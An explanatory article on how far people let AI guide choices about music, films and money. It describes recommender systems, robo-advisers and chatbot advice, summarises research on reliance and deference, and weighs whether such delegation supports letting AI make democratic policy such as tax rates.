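# Letting AI choose: from music, film and money to democratic policymaking

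## What it means to let AI choose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people usually think needs judgement, such as recognising a face, recommending a song or answering a question in prose. Companies have built it into many everyday choices, and some writers propose that governments should use it in making public policy too. "Letting AI choose" can mean anything from reading a suggestion to giving up the decision altogether.

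On her way to work, a schoolteacher listens to a playlist that a music service made for her. At lunch she gets a message from her robo-adviser, an automated service that sets and manages an investment portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. It has sold some of the shares in her pension and bought bonds, because rising prices had pushed shares above the proportion she agreed to. In the afternoon she asks a chatbot whether to pay off her car loan early, and does what it suggests. In the evening she picks a film from the first row on the screen. The playlist and the row of films come from recommender systems, software that ranks items by predicting what a user will choose or like. Should a similar system also set her income tax rate?

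One argument for letting AI make democratic policy is the argument from personal choice. People already let AI guide their music, films, savings and borrowing, and they are reasonable to do so. They should therefore let it make collective choices as well.

Schneier (2023) comes close to this in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, an essay on an idea he shares with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. Restaurant menus, radio dials and ballot papers all force people to reduce detailed wishes to a handful of options, which loses information. Streaming services have reduced this loss for music by combining each listener's history with a broad description of every track. Schneier imagines the same for politics, with a pocket device that votes continually on issues large and small, based on its owner's views. Such a device would be a digital twin, a model built from one citizen's data that predicts or makes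 that person's political choices. He calls the idea science fiction and warns against leaving the AIs to work out what to do, since he thinks democracy needs human deliberation.

### How the software arrives at an answer

The software that rebalances the teacher's pension can follow a fixed rule written by a programmer. The recommendations and the chatbot's answer come from machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions that use adjustable numbers, sometimes many billions of them, to turn an input into an output. Developers collect examples (this listener, this song, played to the end or skipped) and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the examples, rather than writing the rule themselves. They then use the function on new cases.

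The developers also choose what the model is trained to predict. If they train it to predict plays, it will rank songs by predicted plays, whether or not the listener would be glad, on reflection, to have heard them. Plays are evidence of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from behaviour such as clicks or purchases. A considered preference is what a person would want after reflection and with relevant information. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* uses this distinction to challenge proposals to govern by citizens' data, arguing that binge-watching and impulse-buying may be better evidence of people's weaknesses than of their values.

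Developers first train a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and doesn't merely continue a document. It answers the teacher one piece of text at a time, producing each piece based on the text so far. The advice about her loan may well be good, but it depends on what she thought to type in, and the same question in other words can produce a different answer.

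### Reliance, deference and delegation

The teacher relies on a system whenever its output affects her decision at all. She defers when she adopts its answer in place of her own judgement, as she did with the loan. She delegates when she lets a system decide or act without her approving each decision, as she did with the pension. If she had checked the chatbot's answer against the loan agreement and become slightly more inclined to repay, she would have relied on it without deferring.

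Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Agreement between a person and the system is poor evidence of either, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the 22 papers therefore used a multi-step design, which lets researchers compare a person's answers before and after the advice. These measures require a known correct answer, which is easy to arrange in a quiz but much harder for a playlist or a tax rate.

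In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term AI preemptionism for the view that the teacher should replace her own reasons with the output of any system she rightly recognises as an authority in its field. The argument for this view is that if the system has a better track record than she does, mixing in her own hunches will tend to make the result worse. Lange rejects the view. The system may lack a fact that she has, its past success may lead her to assume that it has already taken the fact into account, and it shows no hesitation that might warn her. He thinks she should treat the output as one weighty reason among others.

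That sounds like reliance rather than deference, although Lange's final rule is closer to deference than his label suggests. The teacher follows the system by default, but holds back if the question lies outside the field the system was validated for, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she knows something that the system plausibly did not account for.

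*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" more loosely, to include accepting a single AI answer without revising it, which is deference in the stricter vocabulary. Its experiment is still relevant to the argument from personal choice. In it, 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with scripts that fixed how often it was right at each task. Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. A belief in its accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, and beliefs about accuracy were the main influence on whether people accepted an answer. The tasks did not include voting or setting taxes, and the scripted assistant is a simplification.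 Still, the results are some evidence that confidence gained on one kind of task carries over to another, whether or not the system is accurate there.

### How much the person gives up

Between choosing alone and handing over the choice there are several steps, and each has a counterpart in public policy.

| Step | What the software does | What people still do | The same step for a tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
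| Filtering | Removes some options | Choose among the rest | Ministers see only the rates that pass a budget test |
| Ranking | Puts the options in order | Choose, often from the top | Ministers see rates in order of predicted revenue |
| Advising | Recommends an option | Accept, reject or change it | The finance ministry receives one recommended rate |
| Setting a default | Puts an option into effect unless someone objects | Object or let it stand | The rate follows the system's formula unless parliament votes it down |
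| Deciding | Puts an option into effect | Live with the result | The system's rate becomes law |

The order is based on how much formal control people give up, but the AI's actual influence can follow a different order. A filter that the teacher never notices may shape her evening more than advice she can argue with. A default that almost nobody changes has nearly the same effect as making the decision for people.

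Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a recent version for AI agents, meaning software built around AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as clicking buttons on a website. Its five levels are named after the user's role. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires permission. An observer can only watch.

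Feng and colleagues' main claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every action, and a limited one may run unattended on a narrow job. In government, too, people would still have to decide which row of the table a system belongs in, even if it were proven to forecast tax revenue better than the treasury.

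Writers on public decisions more often use a coarser division. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, people have no part in the decisions. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) borrows this division from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. In its in-the-loop version, an algorithm selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. In the on-the-loop version, the system constantly sorts through the data and automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. In the out-of-the-loop version, the machines decide everything.

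Danaher's middle case is a little awkward, because an official who must choose whether to act on each warrant looks very much like one who approves each decision. His first two cases differ in who starts the process. He also cautions that some models rely on patterns too complex for a person to understand, and that an official who cannot follow the grounds for a recommendation is badly placed to question it, whatever role the rules give her.

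### The stages of a policy

Making tax policy involves at least four jobs: setting goals, forecasting effects, choosing among options and applying the resulting rules to cases. What "AI makes policy" means depends on which of these jobs the AI does.

Setting goals means deciding what the tax is for and how much growth to give up, if necessary, for a more equal distribution of income. Tagiew (2020), in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, says that algorithms have no goals unless engineers put them there, so he takes the goals as given, whether they come from a dictator, an elite or the people. An AI that made policy at this stage would be deciding what the country should value.

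Forecasting is a different sort of work. It means estimating, for example, how revenue or hours worked would change if the top tax rate rose by five points. Tagiew sets out a procedure for predicting the consequences of a rule. The forecaster first looks for a reliable record of what the rule has done before. If there is none, the forecaster analyses data on how people behaved under the same or similar rules, or uses the results of earlier experiments. If no useful data exist, the forecaster runs an experiment, and if the analysis still yields no prediction, simulates the population with models of individual behaviour. An AI system could do all of this and leave every decision to parliament.

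Choosing among options combines the forecasts with the goals. If the goals were complete and precise, the choice would be a calculation, and Tagiew treats it as a search through possible rules for those that best serve the given preferences. But political goals are rarely that complete or precise. When two of them conflict and nobody has said which matters more, whoever picks the rate also decides which goal takes priority, so a system meant to choose only the means also chooses some of the ends.

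The most familiar use is applying existing goals and rules to a single case, such as one taxpayer or one bid. Tax offices have run rule-based software for decades. Danaher's audit system also belongs here, as does Albania's AI minister, to which the government assigned public procurement in 2025. Mistakes at this stage can still seriously harm the person concerned.

So a proposal to let AI make tax policy could mean that AI produces a forecast that ministers are free to ignore, or that it decides how equal the country should be. Even together, the four stages leave out much of what elected politicians do. Lechterman's list of their work includes negotiating compromises, serving on committees and meeting the people a problem affects.

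### Algocracy, technocracy and epistocracy

Algocracy, broadly, is government in which algorithms structure, constrain or make public decisions. The word comes from the study of workplaces. Aneesh (2002), in *Technologically Coded Authority*, a sociology working paper, used it for "the rule of algorithm" in companies, drawing on interviews with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India. In an algocracy, as Aneesh describes it, the software leaves workers no other way to do a task. A bank teller filling in a form on a screen, for example, cannot put the address where the phone number goes. A bureaucracy, by contrast, gets workers to accept rules, and surveillance makes them behave because someone may be watching.

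Aneesh took up the idea again in his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, about people in India who work online for American companies, and Tagiew dates the word "algocracy" to that book. In Danaher's summary of this work, prices structure what people do in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy, though the three overlap a lot.

Danaher brought the term "algocracy" into political philosophy. He uses it for systems in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions and help to process and communicate that data, which shapes how officials and citizens can take part. He is describing something that already exists, and he intends the word to be neutral. He expressly excludes computers that seize control of government and rule in their own interests. Lechterman later used the word for an AI sovereign that rules by its own judgement of justice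 and the common good and is not bound by what citizens prefer. Someone can accept algocracy in Danaher's sense, such as software that picks tax returns for audit, without accepting it in Lechterman's.

Algocracy is related to two older terms, technocracy and epistocracy. Technocracy is rule by technical experts, who choose the means to goals that others may set, as when parliament fixes a revenue target and economists pick the tax rate to meet it. Epistocracy is rule by those who know more about politics, so the better informed would set the target too. The philosopher David Estlund, who made epistocracy a subject of debate, meant rule by a stable group with generally superior knowledge. Danaher follows Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in widening the idea to any group that gets power because it knows better, even if only about a few decisions or for a short time. Algocracy differs from both because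 it describes the mechanism of rule and leaves open whose goals that mechanism serves. Tagiew therefore treats it as an addition to existing forms of government, compatible with dictatorship or democracy.

Danaher's worry about algocracy concerns legitimacy, which is what makes the exercise of coercive political power rightful. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and a government can have one without the other. Instrumentalists hold that only a political procedure's results can justify it. Proceduralists look to qualities of the procedure itself, such as equal participation. Danaher favours a mixture of the two, because judging by results alone could excuse cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, and judging by procedure alone could excuse a respectful process that plainly leads to a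 bad decision.

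## How music and film are recommended, and how far people follow

The argument from personal choice begins with the claim that people already let software choose their music and films. How far that is true depends on how a recommender system makes its list and on what people would have chosen without it.

### Predicting a rating

One way to recommend music is to describe it first. Pandora, an internet radio service, had trained analysts score each song on hundreds of characteristics, which its software could match to a listener's tastes. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, contrast this approach with collaborative filtering, which uses only records of who played, bought or rated what. If other people who liked a viewer's three favourite films also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, the software will recommend it to her without any information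 about its plot or genre.

Some of these records are explicit, such as star ratings and thumbs up, and others are implicit, such as purchases, searches and hours watched. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but scarce, since each person rates only a small fraction of a catalogue. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous, because a single play may have nothing to do with taste. Koren and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to repeated behaviour.

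Netflix ran a public competition, the Netflix Prize, to improve its predictions of star ratings, and most of the components in Koren and colleagues' winning entries used a method called matrix factorisation. The ratings form a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, but only a few cells are filled. The method predicts the missing ratings. It gives each user and each film a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and each position in the list corresponds to a quality that varies between films. The film's number measures how much of that quality it has, and the user's number measures how much the user likes that quality. Either can be negative. To predict a rating, the software multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's number in the same position and adds up the results.

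With only two positions, the teacher's vector might be (1.2, 0.3) and a film's vector (0.9, −0.5). The calculation is then

1.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 1.08 − 0.15 = 0.93.

This is how far above the average she is predicted to rate the film, so if the mean rating is 3.5 stars, the prediction is 4.43. The full method also corrects for films that nearly everyone rates highly and for users who are hard to please. In Koren and colleagues' example, the mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so his estimated rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before accounting for his particular tastes. The teacher's example sets both corrections to zero.

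To find the vectors, the program predicts each known rating and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Suppose the teacher watches the film and gives it five stars, 0.57 more than predicted. The program takes a small fraction of that error, say a tenth. It multiplies this by each of her numbers and adds the results to the film's numbers in the same positions, then does the same for her numbers using the film's. Her vector becomes roughly (1.25, 0.27), the film's becomes (0.97, −0.48), and the prediction rises to 4.58. In practice the program also penalises large numbers, because vectors that fit the known ratings too closely predict new ones badly.

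When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, one dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious stories with strong female leads, and another from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. They worked out these descriptions afterwards by looking at where films fell on each dimension. Some dimensions have no description that a person would recognise, so the teacher may get a prediction of 4.43 stars without a reason she could assess.

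Streaming companies have since added other methods. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) describe the move from matrix factorisation to deep learning, then to sequence models and foundation models. Sequence models treat a viewing history as an ordered series, much as a language model treats a text. Foundation models are large models that a company can adapt to many tasks.

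### Choosing what to rank by

A catalogue may hold millions of songs, and scoring every one for every listener with a large model would be slow and expensive. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains for social media, the software first removes forbidden items, then selects candidates and ranks only those.

The shortlist affects how much people listen, even though they never see it. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test in May 2026 on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service with tens of millions of daily users. One group of users got an extra source of candidates, while the ranking software stayed the same. They spent 1.0% longer playing songs and 1.6% longer playing podcasts than the control group, and the share of displayed playlists that they saved rose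 by 3.0%. These effects are small, but they came from changing one component of a system that engineers had already tuned.

Ranking needs an objective, a quantity by which to sort the candidates. Suppose the system has these predictions about the teacher's evening:

| | Predicted rating | Chance she plays it | Minutes watched if played | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 4.4 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
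| Series B | 3.6 | 30% | 50 | 15 |

A comes first if the company ranks by rating, and B comes first if it ranks by expected minutes, even though the predictions are the same and could be perfectly accurate. The company could also combine the two by converting stars to minutes at some rate, and then A comes first only if a star is worth more than 6.25 minutes. The teacher's data do not contain that rate. If the company picks the rate that keeps the most subscribers paying, it makes retention the objective.

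Netflix changed what its recommender system optimises for after it moved from posting DVDs to streaming. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, recall that in the DVD era a star rating was the main sign that someone had watched a film. Streaming let the company record what people watched, when, on which device and how intensively, and which titles they saw on the screen but didn't choose. The company concluded that there were much better ways to help people find something to watch than focusing on titles with high predicted ratings. According to Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during their study, the system now optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, as proxies for whether members will keep subscribing.

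Music services do something similar. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker behind YouTube Music's homepage and reports tests of several changes to it there. The ranker predicts whether a listener will click on an item, how long they will stay with it, and several other kinds of engagement. Another layer of software then combines the scores into one list.

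### What people play and what they want

Putting series B first serves the teacher well if the extra minutes are evidence of what she wants, but they may not be. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more. A company that ranks by engagement has the same problem as the host, even if it cares only about its users' happiness, because it sees what they consume and has to infer what they want.

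In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Whenever an item grips the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self gets value from a limited number of items and weighs that value against what the user could be doing elsewhere. It can decide whether to stop only when an item doesn't grip the impulsive self, but it also decides whether to open the app at all.

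Some made-up numbers show how engagement can rise while benefit falls in this model. Suppose each item is worth 2 to the reflective self until it has had enough, which happens after five items on average, and the time an item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. Without the impulsive self, an average session lasts five items and leaves the user 5 better off. If each item also has a probability *p* of gripping the impulsive self, the user consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average after the reflective self has had enough. Each of these extra items provides no value and takes time worth 1. When *p* is 0.5, the average session lasts six items and the benefit is 4. When *p* is 0.8, it lasts nine items and the benefit is 1, but a company that measured only session length would record a 50% improvement. If *p* rises above five-sixths, the expected benefit becomes negative and the reflective self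 stays away altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly quit.

More engagement can also be good for the user in this model, for instance when the content improves and the user's reflective self wants more of it. The effect of a feature such as autoplay therefore depends on what it plays.

This is theory, and it doesn't estimate how much of what people stream is watched on impulse. It also assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection, which is open to dispute. Someone who saves documentaries to her watchlist and then watches comedies may be giving in to impulse, or she may like comedies and wish she were the kind of person who didn't. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because people tend to give researchers the answers they think are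 expected.

The closest experimental evidence comes from social media, not film or music. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, with 806 users in the United States. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the participant about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

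Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list. Milli and colleagues' participants also preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, and those tweets expressed much more anger. The gap between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted was therefore clear for political tweets, but not for tweets overall. This gives some reason to doubt that an engagement objective does as much damage in entertainment as it may do in political news, though the study did not examine film choices.

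A stated preference is also not quite the same as a considered one. The participants judged about twenty tweets with no new information and little time to reflect. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by those judgments, the new list contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) have since returned to the question with 715 American users of X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the values that posts express with how strongly the algorithm amplifies those posts. Their premise was that engagement is at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

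### How much viewing starts from recommendations

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, wrote in 2015 that its recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed, and that the other 20% came from search. Aridor and colleagues cite the same article when they apply the 80% figure to the 97 billion hours people watched in the first half of 2026, so their estimate relies on an 11-year-old figure from Netflix itself.

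Even if the 80% figure is exactly right, it does not mean that people defer to Netflix for four-fifths of their viewing, because the screen offers them little else. In 2015 a typical homepage had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each, and software had selected and ordered nearly all of them. The alternative was to search by spelling out a title with a remote control, and people who searched for a film that Netflix didn't have got recommendations instead. Even a half-finished series appeared in a row called Continue Watching, which one of the recommender's algorithms produced. Since Gomez-Uribe and Hunt attribute everything except search to the recommender, the hours people spent continuing a series presumably count towards the 80%.

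A good recommender will also often show people what they would have chosen anyway. Suppose the teacher sits down to watch a particular film and finds it at the top of the screen. Her viewing counts as recommended, although the recommendation only saved her from searching for it. This happens more often as predictions improve, so the recommended share of viewing can rise even if the recommender's influence doesn't.

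To measure the influence of recommendations, researchers have to estimate what people would have watched otherwise. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to estimate this from 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix users in early 2025, with a catalogue of around 7,000 titles. In their statistical model, a title's appeal to a user on a given day depends on what the user has watched before, plus a bonus if the title appears in a prominent place on the homepage. Netflix includes some titles at random to learn about them, which helped the researchers separate the bonus from the user's existing tastes. They then simulated the same users with different recommenders.

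| Replacement for the 2025 recommender | Change in the chance of watching anything on a given day | Change in the concentration of viewing on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

In the simulation, filling the homepage with random titles reduces viewing by only about a sixth, which suggests that people don't simply watch what it recommends. They search, continue something they have already started, or find a random title they can put up with. They would watch different things, though, so the recommender could affect which titles people watch much more than whether they watch. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because the bonus reflects users' trust in the current system, and users would lose some of that trust if the rows became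 random.

For individual titles, the same study finds that users are much more likely to watch a title the system has recommended to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference comes from the system picking users who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect that showing the title on the screen would have on any user. The remaining 42% comes from the chosen users responding more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would.

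So roughly half of the difference comes from good prediction, and the other half is a real effect of recommending. But the 42% depends partly on the form of the model, which multiplies the odds of watching a recommended title by the same amount for every user. If a recommendation triples the odds, someone with a 1% chance of watching goes up to about 3%, while someone with a 10% chance goes up to 25%. The model therefore implies that recommendations do most for people who were already somewhat inclined to watch. This is plausible, but it is an assumption rather than a finding. The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This supports the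 model's account of how people substitute one title for another, but is weaker evidence about how strongly different kinds of people respond.

A recommendation can change what people watch by making them aware of a title or by giving them information about it, such as the system's prediction that they will like it. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Guy Aridor and others on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which tried to separate the two effects and found that information played a meaningful part. If the teacher learns that a film exists, watches the trailer and decides for herself, she has relied on the system without deferring to it. Playing the film just because it appears under "Top Picks" comes closer to deference. Netflix influences her decision even when she watches the trailer first, because its software chooses which picture to show with each title and whether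 to mention an Oscar or a resemblance to something she watched last week.

### What happens when companies change the recommendations

Experiments avoid some of the assumptions that a statistical model needs. Aridor and colleagues analysed a 60-day experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it.

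The group with the improved recommender watched for 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The proportion of sessions that began with a recommended title, rather than with a search, a saved title or one already under way, rose by 0.5%. Aridor and colleagues call this an increase in reliance on recommendations, although the proportion also includes titles that people would have found without help. Changes this small are about what one would expect from two months of adjustments to a system developed over twenty years. Still, people took more of the suggestions when the suggestions got better, which is what they would do if they were judging each one rather than taking whatever came first.

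It is less clear whether they enjoyed themselves more. They gave 0.57% more thumbs up and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour or to the end. But they also started more titles, and the shares that passed the half-hour mark and that earned a thumbs up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think the improved recommendations led people to try some marginal titles they would otherwise have skipped, and conclude that the average title was about as good a match as before.

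In the Netflix experiment, the improved recommender moved recommendations away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, and viewing became 1.2% less concentrated. The most obscure half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because so few people watch those titles that the system has little to learn from. The shift away from the top titles runs against the old worry that recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits. Information about popularity can have that effect, according to Aridor and colleagues' summary of 2006 work by Salganik, Dodds and Watts.

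According to Ranganathan and colleagues, a 2020 study by Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users heard consistently less diverse music through its algorithms than they chose for themselves, and that users whose listening became more diverse tended to move away from the algorithms. This doesn't have to conflict with the Netflix result, because a recommender could keep each listener within a different niche, so that each person hears a narrower range while the audience as a whole spreads out over more songs. It is also uncertain whether the algorithms cause the narrower listening, since people may turn to an algorithmic playlist when they want something familiar in the background.

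Ranganathan and colleagues at Google describe how a music recommender can become repetitive without anyone intending it. Listeners often return to songs they know. A ranker that learns from their clicks puts those songs near the top, where they attract more clicks, and the next version of the ranker learns from those clicks. YouTube Music retrains its ranker continuously on the previous four weeks of activity. The researchers tried six ways of breaking the loop, mostly in two-week tests, each with millions of daily visitors.

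Google's simplest method was to multiply the scores of new releases so that they appeared more often. They did for a few days, but listeners mostly didn't click on them, and other parts of the system, which demote items that people keep passing over, pushed them back down. Over the two weeks, the boost had no significant effect on how much people listened to new releases, and their overall use of the homepage fell by 0.28%.

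A subtler change, correcting for an item's position on the page, had a larger effect. People click on items at the top of a page partly because they are at the top, so a ranker can overrate them. The researchers added a component that estimates how much of each click is due to position, then left its estimate out when ranking items. Listeners spent 4.7% more of their engagement on music they had never played on the service before, and the range of artists widened by 0.8%. Their total use of the homepage did not change significantly. The same adjustment reduced listening to songs less than a week old by 3.4%. Another method, which favoured items for which the ranker's predictions were uncertain, increased listening to those songs by 3.3% but narrowed the range of artists, while total use of the homepage again stayed about the same.

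Listeners who ignore a bad suggestion are not deferring to the ranking system. But their tastes evidently allow for several different mixes of old, new and unfamiliar music, which they will listen to about equally over two weeks. Engineers decide which of these mixes people hear, and a listener would have no easy way to tell that the engineers had decided anything.

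## AI advice on money and personal decisions

People take AI advice about savings, debts, health and relationships, where mistakes can be serious and hard to undo. These uses matter to the argument from personal choice, which would have little bearing on taxes or laws if people let software guide only minor choices, such as which film to watch.

### How a robo-adviser sets a portfolio

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire, which typically covers the client's age, income and savings, when they will need the money, and whether they would sell, wait or buy more if their investments fell by a fifth. The software turns the answers into a risk score and picks a portfolio to match, usually a mix of low-cost funds that hold stocks and bonds.

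Companies' own rules differ, and some simply match each band of scores to a ready-made portfolio. A standard formula from investment theory shows the reasoning:

share in stocks = (expected return on stocks − safe rate) / (risk aversion × variance)

The safe rate is what the client could earn without risk. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average. Risk aversion is a number that measures how much the client dislikes that spread.

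Suppose stocks are expected to return 5 percentage points more than the safe rate, with a volatility of 20%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A client with a risk aversion of 2.5 should then hold 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 50% of her money in stocks. If her risk aversion is 5, she should hold 25%.

The formula comes from weighing the expected gain against a penalty for risk. If *w* is the share in stocks, the gain is 0.05 × *w* and the penalty is half the risk aversion × *w*² × 0.04. The gain grows in proportion to *w* but the penalty grows with *w*², so beyond some point more stocks make the client worse off. For the first client, holding 50% in stocks brings an expected gain of 2.5% a year and a penalty of 1.25%, so the portfolio is worth as much to her as a guaranteed return of 1.25% above the safe rate. For the second client, the same portfolio carries a penalty of 2.5%, which cancels the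 gain.

The client's values enter this calculation only through the risk-aversion number. The other inputs are the company's forecasts. If the company expects stocks to beat the safe rate by 4 points rather than 5, the first client's share falls from 50% to 40%, although nothing about her has changed. If she objects to owning tobacco companies, the formula cannot account for that, so the company has to offer a way to exclude them as a separate option. The risk-aversion number is itself an estimate, based on a few answers about losses that the client may never have experienced. If the questionnaire puts her at 2.5 when on reflection she is closer to 5, the software will put about twice as much in stocks as she should have, even if it applies the formula correctly.

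After that, the software keeps the mix close to its target. Suppose the client puts £5,000 into stocks and £5,000 into bonds, and the stocks rise by 20% while the bonds keep the same value. Stocks now make up £6,000 of her £11,000, or 54.5%. The software sells £500 of stocks and buys bonds with the money, which restores the even split. This delegation is narrow because the software maintains a target that she has already accepted.

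### Who gains from robo-advice

How much an investor gains from a robo-adviser depends largely on how they invested before. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied one that built portfolios around clients' existing holdings and preferences. Poorly diversified clients bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified held fewer stocks afterwards. In a preliminary draft, the researchers found the gains among people who had held fewer than five stocks.

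Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose every stock has the same expected return and a volatility of 40%, and any two stocks have a correlation of 0.25, so they tend to move together, but only loosely. An equal split between two stocks has a volatility of about 32%. With ten stocks it is 23%, and with fifty it is 21%. Someone with two stocks can therefore remove a lot of risk by adding more, without giving up any expected return, while someone with ten has little left to gain.

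In the 2018 working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues report that the software also reduced two common mistakes, though it eliminated neither. One was the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have gone up and keeping those that have gone down. The other was trend chasing, or buying whatever has risen lately. Clients logged in to their accounts more often after they adopted the tool, so they were still paying attention to their investments.

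In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied people in the United States who had managed their own investments before joining a large robo-adviser. After joining, they held more index funds, which track a whole market, and paid lower fees. They also had less home bias, the tendency to put too much money into companies from one's own country. Their Sharpe ratios (return above the safe rate divided by volatility) rose. The stocks in the earlier example have a Sharpe ratio of 5 / 20 = 0.25. Rossi and Utkus attribute the better risk-adjusted performance mainly to lower risk in a 2020 version of the study.

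These clients held fewer separate assets than before, but a single index fund can contain hundreds of companies. Replacing ten stocks with two funds can therefore make a portfolio much more diversified.

Yueshen (2019), in *Discussion of Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, identifies the service as Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, and Utkus worked at Vanguard. The service combined software with human advisers, so the results may not be due to the software alone. Yueshen's summary also mentions a large fall in cash holdings and about six months of rebalancing after clients signed up.

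It is harder to say what these people would have done without a robo-adviser. The adopters in D'Acunto and colleagues' study were demographically similar to other investors, but they traded more and had larger accounts. An (2018), who discussed the paper at a conference, describes the results as a comparison of adopters before and after they started using the robo-adviser, and questions what caused the changes. People may sign up when they have already decided to sort out their finances, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

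Still, it is well understood that the gains come mostly from consistently following old advice to spread the money, keep fees low and avoid chasing winners. A higher Sharpe ratio means more expected return for the same risk, which almost any investor would want, but the questionnaire may still have given the client the wrong amount of risk. An investor who already owns a cheap, broad index fund may get very little for the robo-adviser's fee.

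### Asking a chatbot about money

A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed questionnaire and no formula that a client could look up. It can also advise on almost anything, including whether to use a robo-adviser.

In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with bank accounts for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, about 16% of people who managed any of their own finances used AI to help. Of these, 72% used it to summarise or explain information, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, and 14% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. People used AI most for the harder subjects. About a third of those shopping for pensions or investments had consulted it, as had nearly half of the small group looking for debt advice.

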